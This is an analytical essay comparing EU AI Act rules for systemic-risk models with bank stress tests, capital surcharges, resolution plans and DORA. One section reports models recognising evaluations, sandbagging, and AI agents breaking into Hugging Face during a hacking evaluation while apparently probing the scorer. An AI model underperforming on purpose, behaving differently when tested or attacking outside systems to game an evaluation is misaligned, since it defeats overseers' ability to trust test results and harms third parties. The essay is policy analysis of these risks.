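A provider must update the report when something seriously undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the provider must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is due in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe.

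### The Commission's power to test a model

Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board of member-state representatives. It can do this to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a software interface or other technical means, as the European Commission's *Article 92* page explains.

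A regulation setting out the practical details entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. A decision demanding access must specify the technical means, the conditions and the time limit. The European Commission can set minimum connection speeds so that a provider cannot obstruct a test with a slow connection. The law firm CMS noted that access under the draft could extend to the model's weights (its parameters) and the servers it runs on.

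The Commission does not appear to have announced an Article 92 evaluation as of early December 2026. It sent providers its first formal requests for information in late August, some about external evaluations. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes an evaluation as a possible next step if the answers are insufficient.

### Comparing the two kinds of test

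All 96 euro area banks in the stress test faced the same recession scenario, so readers can compare their results, though differences between the banks' own models make the comparison less precise. AI providers write their own risk scenarios, choose their own tests and decide how many attempts a model gets. A model whose developer rates its cyber risk as moderate is therefore not necessarily safer than one whose developer rates it as high. The AI Office receives the full reports and can try to compare them, but they are based on different scenarios and tests.

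Two reasonable objections to a single compulsory test for AI models are that tests go out of date quickly and that developers may train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, once they are public. But the AI Office could keep a set of tests secret and have every provider run them alongside the provider's own tests. The Code does not require this, although Article 92 would let the Office run such tests on individual models.

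Bank stress tests are more independent than AI model evaluations, but the gap is smaller than it looks. EU banks calculate their own results, much as AI providers do. However, bank supervisors write the scenario, can compare each bank's results with those of dozens of others, and can send inspectors to investigate an odd figure. The US test is more independent than the EU one because the Federal Reserve calculates the results. External evaluators provide a real check on AI models, but the provider chooses the evaluator and can sometimes go without one.

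The public also learns much more about banks than about AI models. Anyone can look up how a large bank would fare in the adverse scenario. Under the Code, a provider must publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can remove sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken the safeguards. Some secrecy is justified, since a full account of how testers got round a safeguard would help other people do the same, but this does not justify withholding overall scores or the name of the external evaluator.

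A provider that signs the Code writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether its model meets them. It may not release the model unless it has found the risks acceptable, which seems stricter than the banking rules, since a bank with a bad result keeps operating and holds more capital. EU supervisors turn a bank's result into guidance partly by judgement. The US formula comes closest to linking results to capital automatically, although the Federal Reserve showed in 2026 that it could vote to switch the link off.

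AI evaluations are clearly better timed than bank stress tests. The EU-wide bank test takes place every two years, while the Code requires a full assessment before each systemic-risk model goes on the market.

### Bank scenarios that miss the shock

The next crisis may not resemble the stress test scenario. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after interest rates rose sharply, whereas rates fell in the Federal Reserve's main scenarios at the time.

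The American reforms may make the tests easier to anticipate and therefore to game. The Federal Reserve published its proposed 2026 scenarios in October 2025 and adopted substantially similar ones in February 2026. If it also publishes its loss models each year, banks could work out which assets require the least capital in the test and buy more of them, even if they were just as risky as others. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in comments reported by American Banker that public feedback would improve the test and increase confidence in it. She has a point, because a bank can hardly contest a requirement based on a model it has never seen.

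The ECB acknowledges other limits in its stress test. The test leaves out the effect on the economy and on other banks if many banks cut lending or sell assets at the same time, as in a fire sale. It also covers cyberattacks only partly. To supplement the test, the ECB ran a separate cyber test in 2024, examined how different interest rates and higher tariffs would change the 2025 results, and planned a follow-up analysis of how banks' reactions would affect one another. Tariff disputes during the 2025 test made its scenario more relevant.

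A stress test can also benefit a bank even if it simulated the wrong crisis. Capital raised to survive a trade war will absorb losses from a property crash just as well, though it may not stop a run by depositors. AI safeguards are much less interchangeable. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will not block requests for help with hacking, so a provider that overlooks a risk may have no protection against it.

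### Models that recognise a test

A model might notice that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham et al. (2025) asked models to judge whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most advanced models at the time, scored 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92.

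A model may recognise a test without acting on that knowledge. Anthropic examined whether such recognition affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour and reported the results in the model's 2025 system card, a published account of its safety tests. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, misaligned behaviour became more common in some cases. Its good results therefore seem to have depended partly on recognising the tests, although this is not evidence that it was hiding a dangerous skill.

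In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. Unlike a bank stress test, in which losses are hypothetical, the evaluation harmed an outside company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

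The Code addresses much of this. Its definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming, and signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise this risk. They can make tests more realistic, give the model extra training to bring out hidden abilities, or check its reasoning for signs that it may have detected a test. They must also leave a safety margin for abilities that the tests may have missed. These measures are sensible, but the Code does not specify how much awareness of being tested makes a result unreliable, and it lets the provider decide how large the margin should be.

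Monitoring after release offers another check, because real users do not behave like testers. Under the Code, providers must generally give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. By then, however, the model is already in use, and a provider that has released the weights for download cannot recall the copies.

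## Risk mitigation duties and capital surcharges

A bank that does badly in a stress test usually has to hold more capital, whereas a signatory of the Code of Practice that finds an unacceptable risk must add safeguards or withhold the model.

### The layers of a capital requirement

A large euro area bank has to meet several capital requirements stacked on top of each other. The table shows them for an invented bank with €600 billion of risk-weighted assets and a G-SIB surcharge of 1.5%. The Pillar 2 figures come from the ECB's annual supervision report (2026), which gives a median requirement of 2.3% and average guidance of 1.1% for 2025. The countercyclical buffer varies by country, and 0.5% is an assumption.

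| Layer | Share of risk-weighted assets | € billion | Who sets it |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Minimum | 8.0% | 48.0 | EU law, following the Basel standards |
| Pillar 2 requirement | 2.3% | 13.8 | ECB, for each bank |
| Capital conservation buffer | 2.5% | 15.0 | EU law |
| Countercyclical buffer | 0.5% | 3.0 | National authorities |
| G-SIB surcharge | 1.5% | 9.0 | National authority, using the bank's score |
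| Pillar 2 guidance | 1.1% | 6.6 | ECB, for each bank |
| **Total** | **15.9%** | **95.4** | |

The minimum is the same for every bank. The Pillar 2 requirement covers risks that the minimum misses or underestimates, such as a loan book concentrated in one industry. The bank can draw on the conservation buffer in bad years. National authorities raise the countercyclical buffer when lending grows too fast and can release it in a downturn. The ECB's requirements and guidance averaged 15.6% across the banks it supervises directly, which would be €93.6 billion for this bank.

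The bank can meet part of the first two layers with bonds that absorb losses once shareholders' money has run out. The rest must be CET1 capital: €27 billion of the minimum, about €7.8 billion of the Pillar 2 requirement, and all of the buffers, surcharge and guidance, or €68.4 billion altogether. (Large banks must also issue further loss-absorbing debt for use in a failure.)

Suppose the bank has exactly €68.4 billion of CET1 and starts losing money. The first €6.6 billion of losses takes it below the ECB's guidance, which leads to questions from its supervisors but no automatic penalty. The next €27 billion uses up the buffers and the surcharge, and the limits on dividends and bonuses tighten as the shortfall grows. The bank would breach its minimum and Pillar 2 requirements only after losing €33.6 billion. Most banks have more room. Banks under direct supervision had an average CET1 ratio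 of 16.1% in the third quarter of 2025. At that ratio, the hypothetical bank would have €96.6 billion of CET1.

The capital demand depends on risk weights as well as the percentages, and many large banks estimate those weights with their own models. If a model lowers the average weight on €100 billion of loans from 50% to 40%, risk-weighted assets fall by €10 billion and the capital demand falls by about €1.6 billion. Banks need the ECB's permission to use these models or change them materially. The ECB's model investigations in 2025 produced an average of 16 findings each, almost half of them high-severity. Like AI developers, banks have some influence over how their own risk is measured, but the ECB checks their models and can refuse to approve them.

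### How large should a surcharge be?

The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge*, a 2015 staff paper, turns the method Tarullo described, which equalizes the expected damage from bank failures, into a formula. It starts from an equation:

H₁ × P₁ = H₂ × P₂

H₁ is the harm that the G-SIB's failure would cause, and P₁ is the probability that it fails. H₂ and P₂ are the same quantities for an ordinary large bank, which the paper calls the reference bank.

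The next step is to work out how far extra capital reduces the probability of failure. The staff looked at the yearly returns of the 50 largest US banks between 1987 and 2014, measured against risk-weighted assets, and fitted a curve to the worst 5% of results. On this curve, every additional 2.18 percentage points of capital divides the probability of failure by about 2.72, the mathematical constant e. A surcharge of s points therefore gives:

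P₁ ÷ P₂ = e^(−s ÷ 2.18)

Combining the two equations gives the surcharge:

s = 2.18 × ln(H₁ ÷ H₂)

If the failure would cause twice the harm, the surcharge is 2.18 × 0.693, or about 1.5%; if it would cause five times the harm, the surcharge is about 3.5%. By this formula, the hypothetical bank's €9 billion surcharge would roughly halve its chance of failing. The staff did not have to estimate the capital that every bank must hold anyway or the capital ratio at which a bank fails, because both cancel out of the equations.

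The surcharge depends heavily on the choice of reference bank. For JPMorgan Chase, which scored 473 on the international scale at the time, a reference bank at the G-SIB cut-off of 130 points implied a surcharge between 2.5% and 3.2%. A reference bank with $50 billion of assets and a score of 3 implied one between 9.6% and 12.4%. The paper defends the higher cut-off on the grounds that it matches international standards and falls in a wide gap between the eighth-highest US score, 146, and the ninth, 51. These reasons are sensible, but they have little to do with how much harm society should accept.

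The data and the formula also have flaws that would make the surcharges too low. Very large losses are rare, government rescues prevented some in 2008, and a bank drops out of the sample when it fails. The formula assumes that harm rises in proportion to the score, although the paper gives reasons to think it rises faster. However, reforms since the crisis have probably made large losses less likely, which would make the surcharges too high. The staff assumed that the errors in the loss data roughly cancelled out. The Federal Reserve also considered setting surcharges by weighing their costs and benefits for the whole economy instead.

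### The US plan to lower surcharges

A US G-SIB calculates two scores and must meet the higher of the two resulting capital surcharges. Method 1 is close to the Basel Committee's score. Method 2, which usually gives the higher surcharge, replaces substitutability with the bank's use of short-term wholesale funding, meaning large borrowing that lenders can quickly withdraw. Method 1 compares a bank with the world's other large banks, so the bank's score stays about the same when they all grow together. Method 2 multiplies most of the bank's dollar amounts by fixed coefficients from 2015, so growth and inflation raise the score.

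In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed changing Method 2. According to its *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), the eight US G-SIBs' Method 2 scores rose by 18% in aggregate between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, while their Method 1 scores fell by 3%. The proposal would therefore divide the fixed numbers by 1.2 and then adjust them each year for growth in nominal GDP. It would also set surcharges in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, and use averages over the year for some figures, so that banks gain less by shrinking temporarily in December.

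If a bank has a Method 2 score of 600, with 120 points from short-term funding, dividing the other 480 points by 1.2 gives 400 and lowers the score to 520. Under the present steps, and with no change to the funding part, its surcharge would drop from 3.0% to 2.5%, or $2.5 billion less capital for every $500 billion of risk-weighted assets. The law firm Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) puts the projected average surcharge at 2.3%, down from 2.7%.

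The Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to consult on this and two related proposals (ABA Banking Journal, *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements*, 2026). Michael Barr, who voted against, called the surcharge changes "unnecessary and unwise" and estimated that the G-SIBs would save around $60 billion in capital (Schroeder, *US regulators soften bank capital rules, freeing billions for lending and buybacks*, 2026). Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the Federal Reserve that G-SIB requirements should rise instead (Better Markets, 2026). The banks' trade groups argued that the 2015 rule was flawed because nobody had updated it to account for a decade of economic growth (BPI and Financial Services Forum, 2026).

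The banks have a good argument for indexing, since a bank that grows at the same rate as the economy does not obviously become more dangerous to it. The one-off cut is harder to defend. The Federal Reserve derived the factor of 1.2 from the gap between the two methods, and so treated Method 1 as the correct measure. But Method 1 scores would barely change if all the world's large banks became bigger and riskier at the same time.

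The proposal was still pending in early December 2026. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected to finish the surcharge rule and the wider Basel package soon but gave no completion date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reported that she expected the Basel rules before the end of the year, and that bankers and lawyers no longer expected major changes to the text. Better Markets has sued, accusing Bowman of secretly meeting the heads of large banks to shape the rules. The Federal Reserve and Bowman have asked the court to dismiss the case as premature, according to Perera's *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (2026).

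### Safety frameworks and risk tiers

Under the Code of Practice, each signatory sets its own risk limits in a safety framework. The framework must describe how the provider assesses risks, when it considers them acceptable, and which safeguards it will use. The provider must give the AI Office the full framework within five business days of confirming it and review it at least once a year.

The provider must define measurable risk tiers for each of the four risks the Code names. It must base them on the model's capabilities but may add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave. At least one tier must be higher than the model has yet reached, and the provider must estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. For other systemic risks, it can use different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

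An invented provider might define three tiers for cyber offence:

- **Tier 1:** the model helps skilled attackers work faster.
- **Tier 2:** the model lets people with ordinary technical training carry out attacks that now need a team of experts.
- **Tier 3:** the model can carry out such attacks on many targets without human help.

The provider then needs a test for each tier. It might decide that Tier 2 begins when the model solves 50% of a set of hacking exercises. The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for errors in the tests, later improvements in the model, and users bypassing the safeguards. With a margin of 10 percentage points, any model scoring at least 40% would need the Tier 2 safeguards.

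The framework also needs to specify how many attempts a model gets at each exercise, because extra attempts alone could move a model from Tier 1 to Tier 2.

For each tier, the framework must describe safeguards that would make the risk acceptable. The Code's examples include removing dangerous material from training data, training the model to refuse some requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and initially giving access only to vetted users. Safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them and suit the way the provider releases the model. For example, an output filter on the provider's servers does not affect copies of the model that people download and run on their own computers.

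The provider must then judge whether the risks are acceptable, both individually and together. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds that they are. If it finds that they aren't, or can foresee that they soon won't be, it must act before going further. It can add safeguards, restrict access, delay the release or withdraw the model, and it must then assess the risks again. Setting aside any amount of money does not allow it to continue with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable.

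### Who sets the limits

The provider makes most of the important choices in this process. At a bank, they belong mainly to public authorities.

| Choice | Large euro area bank | Signatory of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure the risk | Law, or the bank's own models with ECB approval | Provider, within the Code's quality rules |
| How much risk is acceptable | Lawmakers and supervisors, through capital ratios | Provider, which must justify its criteria |
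| How much to add for uncertainty | Mainly supervisors, through buffers and guidance | Provider, through the safety margin |
| Which precautions to take | The bank can add capital or reduce its risks | Provider chooses the safeguards |
| Whether to continue | The bank, unless it breaches requirements or supervisors step in | Provider, unless the Commission steps in |

The Code constrains these choices somewhat. A provider must explain its boundaries to the AI Office, and a margin of zero would be hard to justify. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, so a very loose framework would not protect the provider for long. But the Code does not require providers to set the same boundaries, and a provider with a strict framework may lose customers to one with a looser one.

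Developers also know that competitors may be less careful. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. A bank, by contrast, cannot lower its own capital requirement because a rival has less capital. OpenAI's position is understandable for a company facing competition, and more honest than pretending that competition does not matter. The company promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

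### Does the missing cushion matter?

An AI provider needs no minimum capital to release a systemic-risk model. The best argument against requiring it is that capital would do little to prevent the harms the AI Act covers, such as an attack on a hospital network. The Federal Reserve's formula depends on a known relationship between capital and the probability of failure, and there is no comparable relationship between capital and misuse.

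Some harms are also beyond compensation. If a model helped someone start a deadly epidemic, no fund could restore the lives lost, and the damage could be many times more than the company is worth. It makes more sense to spend money on testing and safeguards beforehand than to keep it in reserve. Requiring a large reserve might even reduce safety spending at a small developer, and it would favour companies that are already rich.

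Capital also makes owners bear more of the losses from the risks they take, which safeguards cannot do. If a developer has €2 billion of its own money and its model causes €50 billion of damage, its owners lose at most €2 billion. A surcharge that rose with a model's capabilities or reach would also raise the developer's costs as it became more dangerous, even before any accident. The Code's tiers can have a similar effect, since higher tiers need more expensive safeguards, but the provider designs the tiers.

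Critics of the Code have a stronger argument when they object that developers set and apply their own risk limits than when they object to the lack of a capital requirement. If a bank could do the same with its capital ratio, explaining its choice to the ECB and then certifying its own compliance, few people would call the ratio a requirement.

Defenders of letting providers set their own tiers can reply that the AI Office does not yet know enough to set the limits. It has nothing like the 27 years of loss data behind the Federal Reserve's curve, and a bad official threshold could focus everyone on the wrong test. This is a good reason to begin with providers' own tiers, but it only weakly supports keeping them indefinitely. The Federal Reserve's method could give JPMorgan Chase a surcharge anywhere from 2.5% to more than 12%, depending on the reference bank and the statistical error, and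 the board still chose a binding number. The AI Office could begin with one or two common limits, for example on how much a model may help a novice make a biological weapon, and leave the other tiers to providers.

### Insurance and liability

Compulsory insurance could serve some of the same purposes as capital without requiring every developer to keep billions in reserve. An insurer would have its own money at stake, so it might inspect the model, demand better safeguards and charge careless developers more. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for the operators of high-risk AI systems, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other damage. In 2022 the Commission instead proposed a directive that would have made fault easier to prove but would not have required insurance. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.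 The AI Act does not require providers of systemic-risk models to carry insurance.

Nuclear power offers a precedent. Under the revised Paris Convention, in force since 2022, countries must generally make the operator of a nuclear plant liable for at least €700 million of damage. The operator must cover this liability with insurance or other financial security, such as a guarantee. A similar rule could require AI providers to show that they could pay claims up to a fixed amount, and let them choose the form of security.

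Insurers depend on covering many separate risks that do not all go wrong together. A car insurer can predict next year's accidents fairly well because one driver's crash rarely causes another's. But a serious flaw in a widely used AI model could produce thousands of claims in the same week. Insurers would probably exclude the worst cases or cap their payments, which would leave the public exposed to the losses that matter most. Insurance therefore seems better suited to ordinary and medium-sized harms than to catastrophes.

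The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to make developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe. When a model causes harm that could easily have been far worse, a court would add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. Suppose an accident does €10 million of damage but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing €50 billion. The court could add €50 million, which is the larger loss multiplied by its probability. Weil would combine this with compulsory insurance so that developers could pay. The idea is economically sound, but courts would have to estimate very uncertain probabilities, and courts in most European legal systems are reluctant to award punitive damages.

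For now, Europe relies mainly on ordinary liability law, which is about to become stricter. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even when they were not at fault. It also covers defective components, which may include an AI model built into another company's product. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and, if the company refuses, presume the product was defective.

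The directive has no general cap on compensation, but it does not require manufacturers to have insurance or enough money to pay. People can claim only for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, and companies and public bodies cannot claim at all. If criminals used an AI model to shut down a hospital, an injured patient might have a claim, but the hospital would have to rely on other law. The patient would still need to show that the model was defective and that the defect contributed to the injury. The criminals' involvement would not in itself reduce the provider's liability, but the provider could try to escape liability by arguing that the defect was undiscoverable given the scientific knowledge at the time.

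## Living wills and planning for a developer's failure or a model's withdrawal

Extra capital makes a bank's failure less likely but not impossible, so since 2008 regulators have required plans, usually called living wills, for the failure of large banks. A good plan keeps payments and other essential services running and makes investors bear the losses instead of taxpayers. The AI Act lets the Commission have a model taken off the market, but it does not appear to require a plan for the people and businesses that depend on the model.

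### Who writes a living will

EU law splits the living will into two documents. The bank writes a recovery plan, which explains how it would repair its own finances after heavy losses, for example by selling a subsidiary or issuing shares. A separate resolution authority writes the resolution plan, which covers what officials would do if recovery failed. For significant institutions in the euro area, this authority is the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency. The Board can order a bank to change anything it finds would obstruct the resolution plan, such as a tangled group structure.

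In the United States, the bank writes the whole plan, and the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, review it. Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform law after the financial crisis, requires a strategy for "rapid and orderly resolution under bankruptcy" (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans*, 2016). The US plan has to work in an ordinary bankruptcy court, whereas the EU plan relies on special powers that let officials take control of the bank.

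A US bank knows its operations better than any official does, but it has an incentive to make its failure look easy to manage. The Single Resolution Board has no such incentive, though it depends on banks for much of its information.

### Loss-absorbing debt

When an ordinary company goes bankrupt, a court can freeze its debts for months while it works out who gets what. A large bank cannot wait that long, because its customers need their money every day. It needs new capital almost immediately, when nobody wants to invest in it.

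Loss-absorbing debt solves this problem in advance. It consists of bonds that the authority can write down or turn into shares if the bank fails, a process called a bail-in. The table shows how this works for a hypothetical bank that loses €8 billion.

| € billion | Before | After the loss | After the bail-in |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assets | 100 | 92 | 92 |
| Deposits | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Other ordinary debts | 15 | 15 | 15 |
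| Loss-absorbing bonds | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Capital | 6 | −2 | 7 |

The old shareholders lose everything. The bondholders give up claims of €9 billion and receive shares in a bank with €7 billion of capital, so they lose €2 billion. Depositors lose nothing, and the bank can open the next morning with more capital than it had before the loss. If the bank had raised that €9 billion from depositors instead, the authority would have had to take money from them or ask the government for €9 billion to reach the same result.

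The international standard requires G-SIBs to hold capital and loss-absorbing debt worth at least 18% of risk-weighted assets, on top of their capital buffers. But a bail-in brings in no cash. If depositors still distrust the bank, they can keep withdrawing money, and the bank may need a large emergency loan even though its capital is sound.

### The US plans that failed in 2016

In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight large banks under review: JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon. They found that each plan was "not credible or would not facilitate an orderly resolution". Only the FDIC reached that conclusion about Goldman Sachs, and only the Federal Reserve about Morgan Stanley. Neither agency reached it about Citigroup, although that bank's plan also had weaknesses to correct.

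The Federal Reserve's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* (2016) lists the defects. Several banks had the same ones:

| Defect | Banks | Required change |
|---|---|---|
| Poor estimates of the cash each part of the group would need | Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, State Street | Better models, and enough cash in the right subsidiaries |
| Weak rules for keeping the group easy to split up | Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street, Wells Fargo | Clear rules on legal structure, and procedures for applying them |
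| Too little known about services that several parts of the group share | Bank of New York Mellon, State Street, Wells Fargo | A map of all critical services and the businesses that rely on them |
| Vague triggers for emergency action | Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase | Clear triggers, or a project plan for introducing them |

JPMorgan Chase also had to estimate the cost of winding down its derivatives if its trading subsidiaries lost their investment-grade credit ratings. Wells Fargo's plan contained so many material errors that the agencies doubted its overall preparations and required it to introduce proper quality control.

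The banks had until 1 October to correct these defects. If they did not, the agencies could impose stricter capital or liquidity requirements or limit their growth, and after two more years could force them to sell parts of the business. In December 2016 the agencies found that Wells Fargo had not corrected two of its three defects. They barred it from setting up new international banking entities or buying non-bank subsidiaries until it corrected them, which it did the following spring.

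The banks had to find out which computer systems and staff their subsidiaries shared, and some had to change how they organised the group. This is good evidence that a planning requirement can have practical effects. A later review found no defects serious enough for sanctions at any of the eight banks, according to FindKnowDo's *FDIC and FRB Assess Resolution Plans of the Eight Largest Domestic Banks*. Six still had weaknesses in their ability to produce reliable data under stress. However, reviewers cannot be sure that a plan will work until the bank fails.

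### The plan that Switzerland did not use

On 19 March 2023 Credit Suisse became the first G-SIB to face imminent resolution, according to the Expert Group on Banking Stability, which studied the case for the Swiss government. The Swiss financial regulator FINMA (2023) reported that clients had lost trust in the bank after years of scandals and management errors, and that by mid-March their withdrawals threatened it with immediate insolvency. FINMA had given Credit Suisse's resolution planning full marks months earlier (Al Arabiya, *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says*, 2023).

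The Swiss authorities did not use the prepared plan. Over one weekend, the government invoked emergency powers, arranged a takeover by the rival bank UBS and promised billions in public money to cover some of UBS's possible losses. FINMA cancelled about CHF 16 billion of a riskier type of bond but left intact about CHF 57 billion of debt intended for a bail-in.

Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, explained the decision in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that month. She said the plan was legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage and set off an international financial crisis. Several American banks had just failed, and she did not think it was the moment for Switzerland to become the first country to wind up a global bank.

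The Financial Stability Board reviewed the Credit Suisse case and concluded that Switzerland could have resolved the bank under the existing international framework (finews.asia, *FSB: Other Options Existed for Credit Suisse Takeover*). It also accepted that the takeover had preserved financial stability (BusinessLIVE, *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes*, 2023).

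Keller-Sutter's reasons are understandable, since nobody had tried such a plan on a global bank and a buyer was available. But they would apply to almost any large bank in a crisis. If officials will use a plan only when markets are calm, investors may reasonably expect another rescue. The plan was also partly aimed at the wrong problem. Credit Suisse had reported a CET1 ratio of 14.1% at the end of 2022, so it lacked trust and cash more than capital, and a bail-in alone might not have stopped the withdrawals.

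Urban Angehrn, then FINMA's chief executive, argued that the preparations had still helped because they gave the authorities options they had lacked ten years earlier (Swissinfo). He has a point, because a government with a workable alternative can bargain harder with a buyer, but that benefit is much smaller than the one the rules were meant to provide.

### Taking an AI model off the market

Under the AI Act, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as the European Commission's *Article 93* page sets out. The Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as stopping further supply, and recall as aiming to get back or disable what customers already have. Signatories of the Code must also take such steps themselves if they find a model's risks unacceptable. Both provisions aim to stop dangerous models, and neither the Act nor the Code requires a transition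 period for customers who depend on them.

Neither the Act's chapter on general-purpose models nor the Code's safety chapter appears to require a provider to plan for:

- its own insolvency;
- continued service to dependent users if it closes or withdraws a model;
- safe custody of the model's weights after it has gone.

Article 18 of the Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, requires member states to make sure that authorities can still get a system's technical documents if its provider goes bankrupt. There is no similar rule for systemic-risk models. The European Commission's Code requires signatories to keep documents about a model for at least ten years after release, but it is unclear who would keep them if the company closed during that time.

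The Code comes closest to requiring financial preparation in its rule on resources, under which a signatory's management must oversee the allocation of enough staff, money and computing power to the people responsible for systemic risk. The rule is sensible for a working company, but it doesn't require the company to set money aside for its own closure.

Protecting the weights is a more serious problem. A signatory must protect them until it publishes them for download or securely deletes them, unless the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. This duty formally continues during insolvency, but the security team may have left, and an administrator whose job is to repay creditors will see the weights as one of the company's most valuable assets. A buyer that offers the model in the EU would have to comply with the Act but might not sign the Code, which is voluntary.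 The Act may not apply to a buyer outside the EU that does not offer the model there.

### Critical technology suppliers under DORA

EU financial law comes closer to planning for the loss of an AI provider. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers the technology that banks, insurers and other financial firms depend on. It sets separate rules for the firms and for their most important suppliers.

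DORA requires a bank to have an exit plan for any outside technology service it uses for a critical or important function. The bank must consider how the supplier might fail, identify alternatives, work out how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house, and test the plan. The contract must require the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period, and must give the bank access to its data if the supplier becomes insolvent. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* notes that suppliers of AI models can expect financial customers to insist on such terms. The European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets issued a statement on the most advanced AI models in July 2026, but it put no new legal duties on the developers.

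The same authorities decide which suppliers are critical to the EU financial sector. They collect the contract registers that financial firms must keep, and assess each supplier's systemic importance, its role in critical functions and how easily customers could replace it. Mondo Visione's *The European Supervisory Authorities Designate Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025) explains that a supplier can object before the final decision. The authorities then examine whether critical suppliers manage their technology risks properly.

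ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg and SAP. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models, but no company that mainly develops AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, was on the list in early December 2026. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected a designation "sooner rather than later".

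Even a designated supplier does not have to write a living will. DORA requires the customer to plan for the supplier's failure, which is practical because a bank knows which of its services use a particular model. But each bank plans separately, so 50 banks could all name the same rival as their alternative without knowing whether it could serve them all. The exit-plan rules apply only to finance. Under EU cybersecurity law, hospitals have only general duties to prepare for disruptions.

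### Could users simply switch to another model?

For most users of a model, a failure plan like a large bank's would be excessive. A bank's failure can destroy people's savings, but users who lose a model usually just have to find another. Several companies sell models with similar abilities, and a well-designed product can change models with fairly little work. Many customers have done this before, because developers regularly retire old models. If a model's weights are available for download, users can keep running it after the developer has gone, although they may have to fix any new flaws themselves.

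Developers give notice before a planned retirement, but an insolvency may come without warning. A company that has adapted a model to its own data may lose that version if it exists only on the provider's servers. A hospital may have to test a replacement for weeks before relying on it.

The rivals also need enough computing capacity. Suppose three developers handle 40%, 35% and 25% of all requests, and the largest shuts down overnight. The other two would have to handle about 67% more work. If each had 15% spare capacity, they could take over less than a quarter of the lost requests. They might be able to rent the failed company's chips, but probably not by the next morning. If a cloud outage caused the shutdown, rivals using the same cloud might be down too.

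The best reason to require some planning, even in a market with many good substitutes, is that a failed company's weights still have to be secured. If a model can help people carry out serious cyberattacks, someone has to guard or delete it when its developer can no longer pay the staff.

A short wind-down plan would deal with most of this by naming who takes charge of the weights, how customers get their data and adapted models back, and how long the service would continue. International standards for clearing houses and payment systems are a useful precedent, because these firms also matter mainly for the service they provide. They must have a plan for recovery or orderly closure and hold enough liquid assets to cover at least six months of operating expenses. If keeping a model secure and available to essential users cost €20 million a month, the same rule would require €120 million. That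 would burden a small developer, so three months might be enough where customers could switch easily. The AI Office would also need the power to reject a weak plan, because a developer in financial trouble has little reason to spend money on its own closure.

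## Incident reporting and cybersecurity

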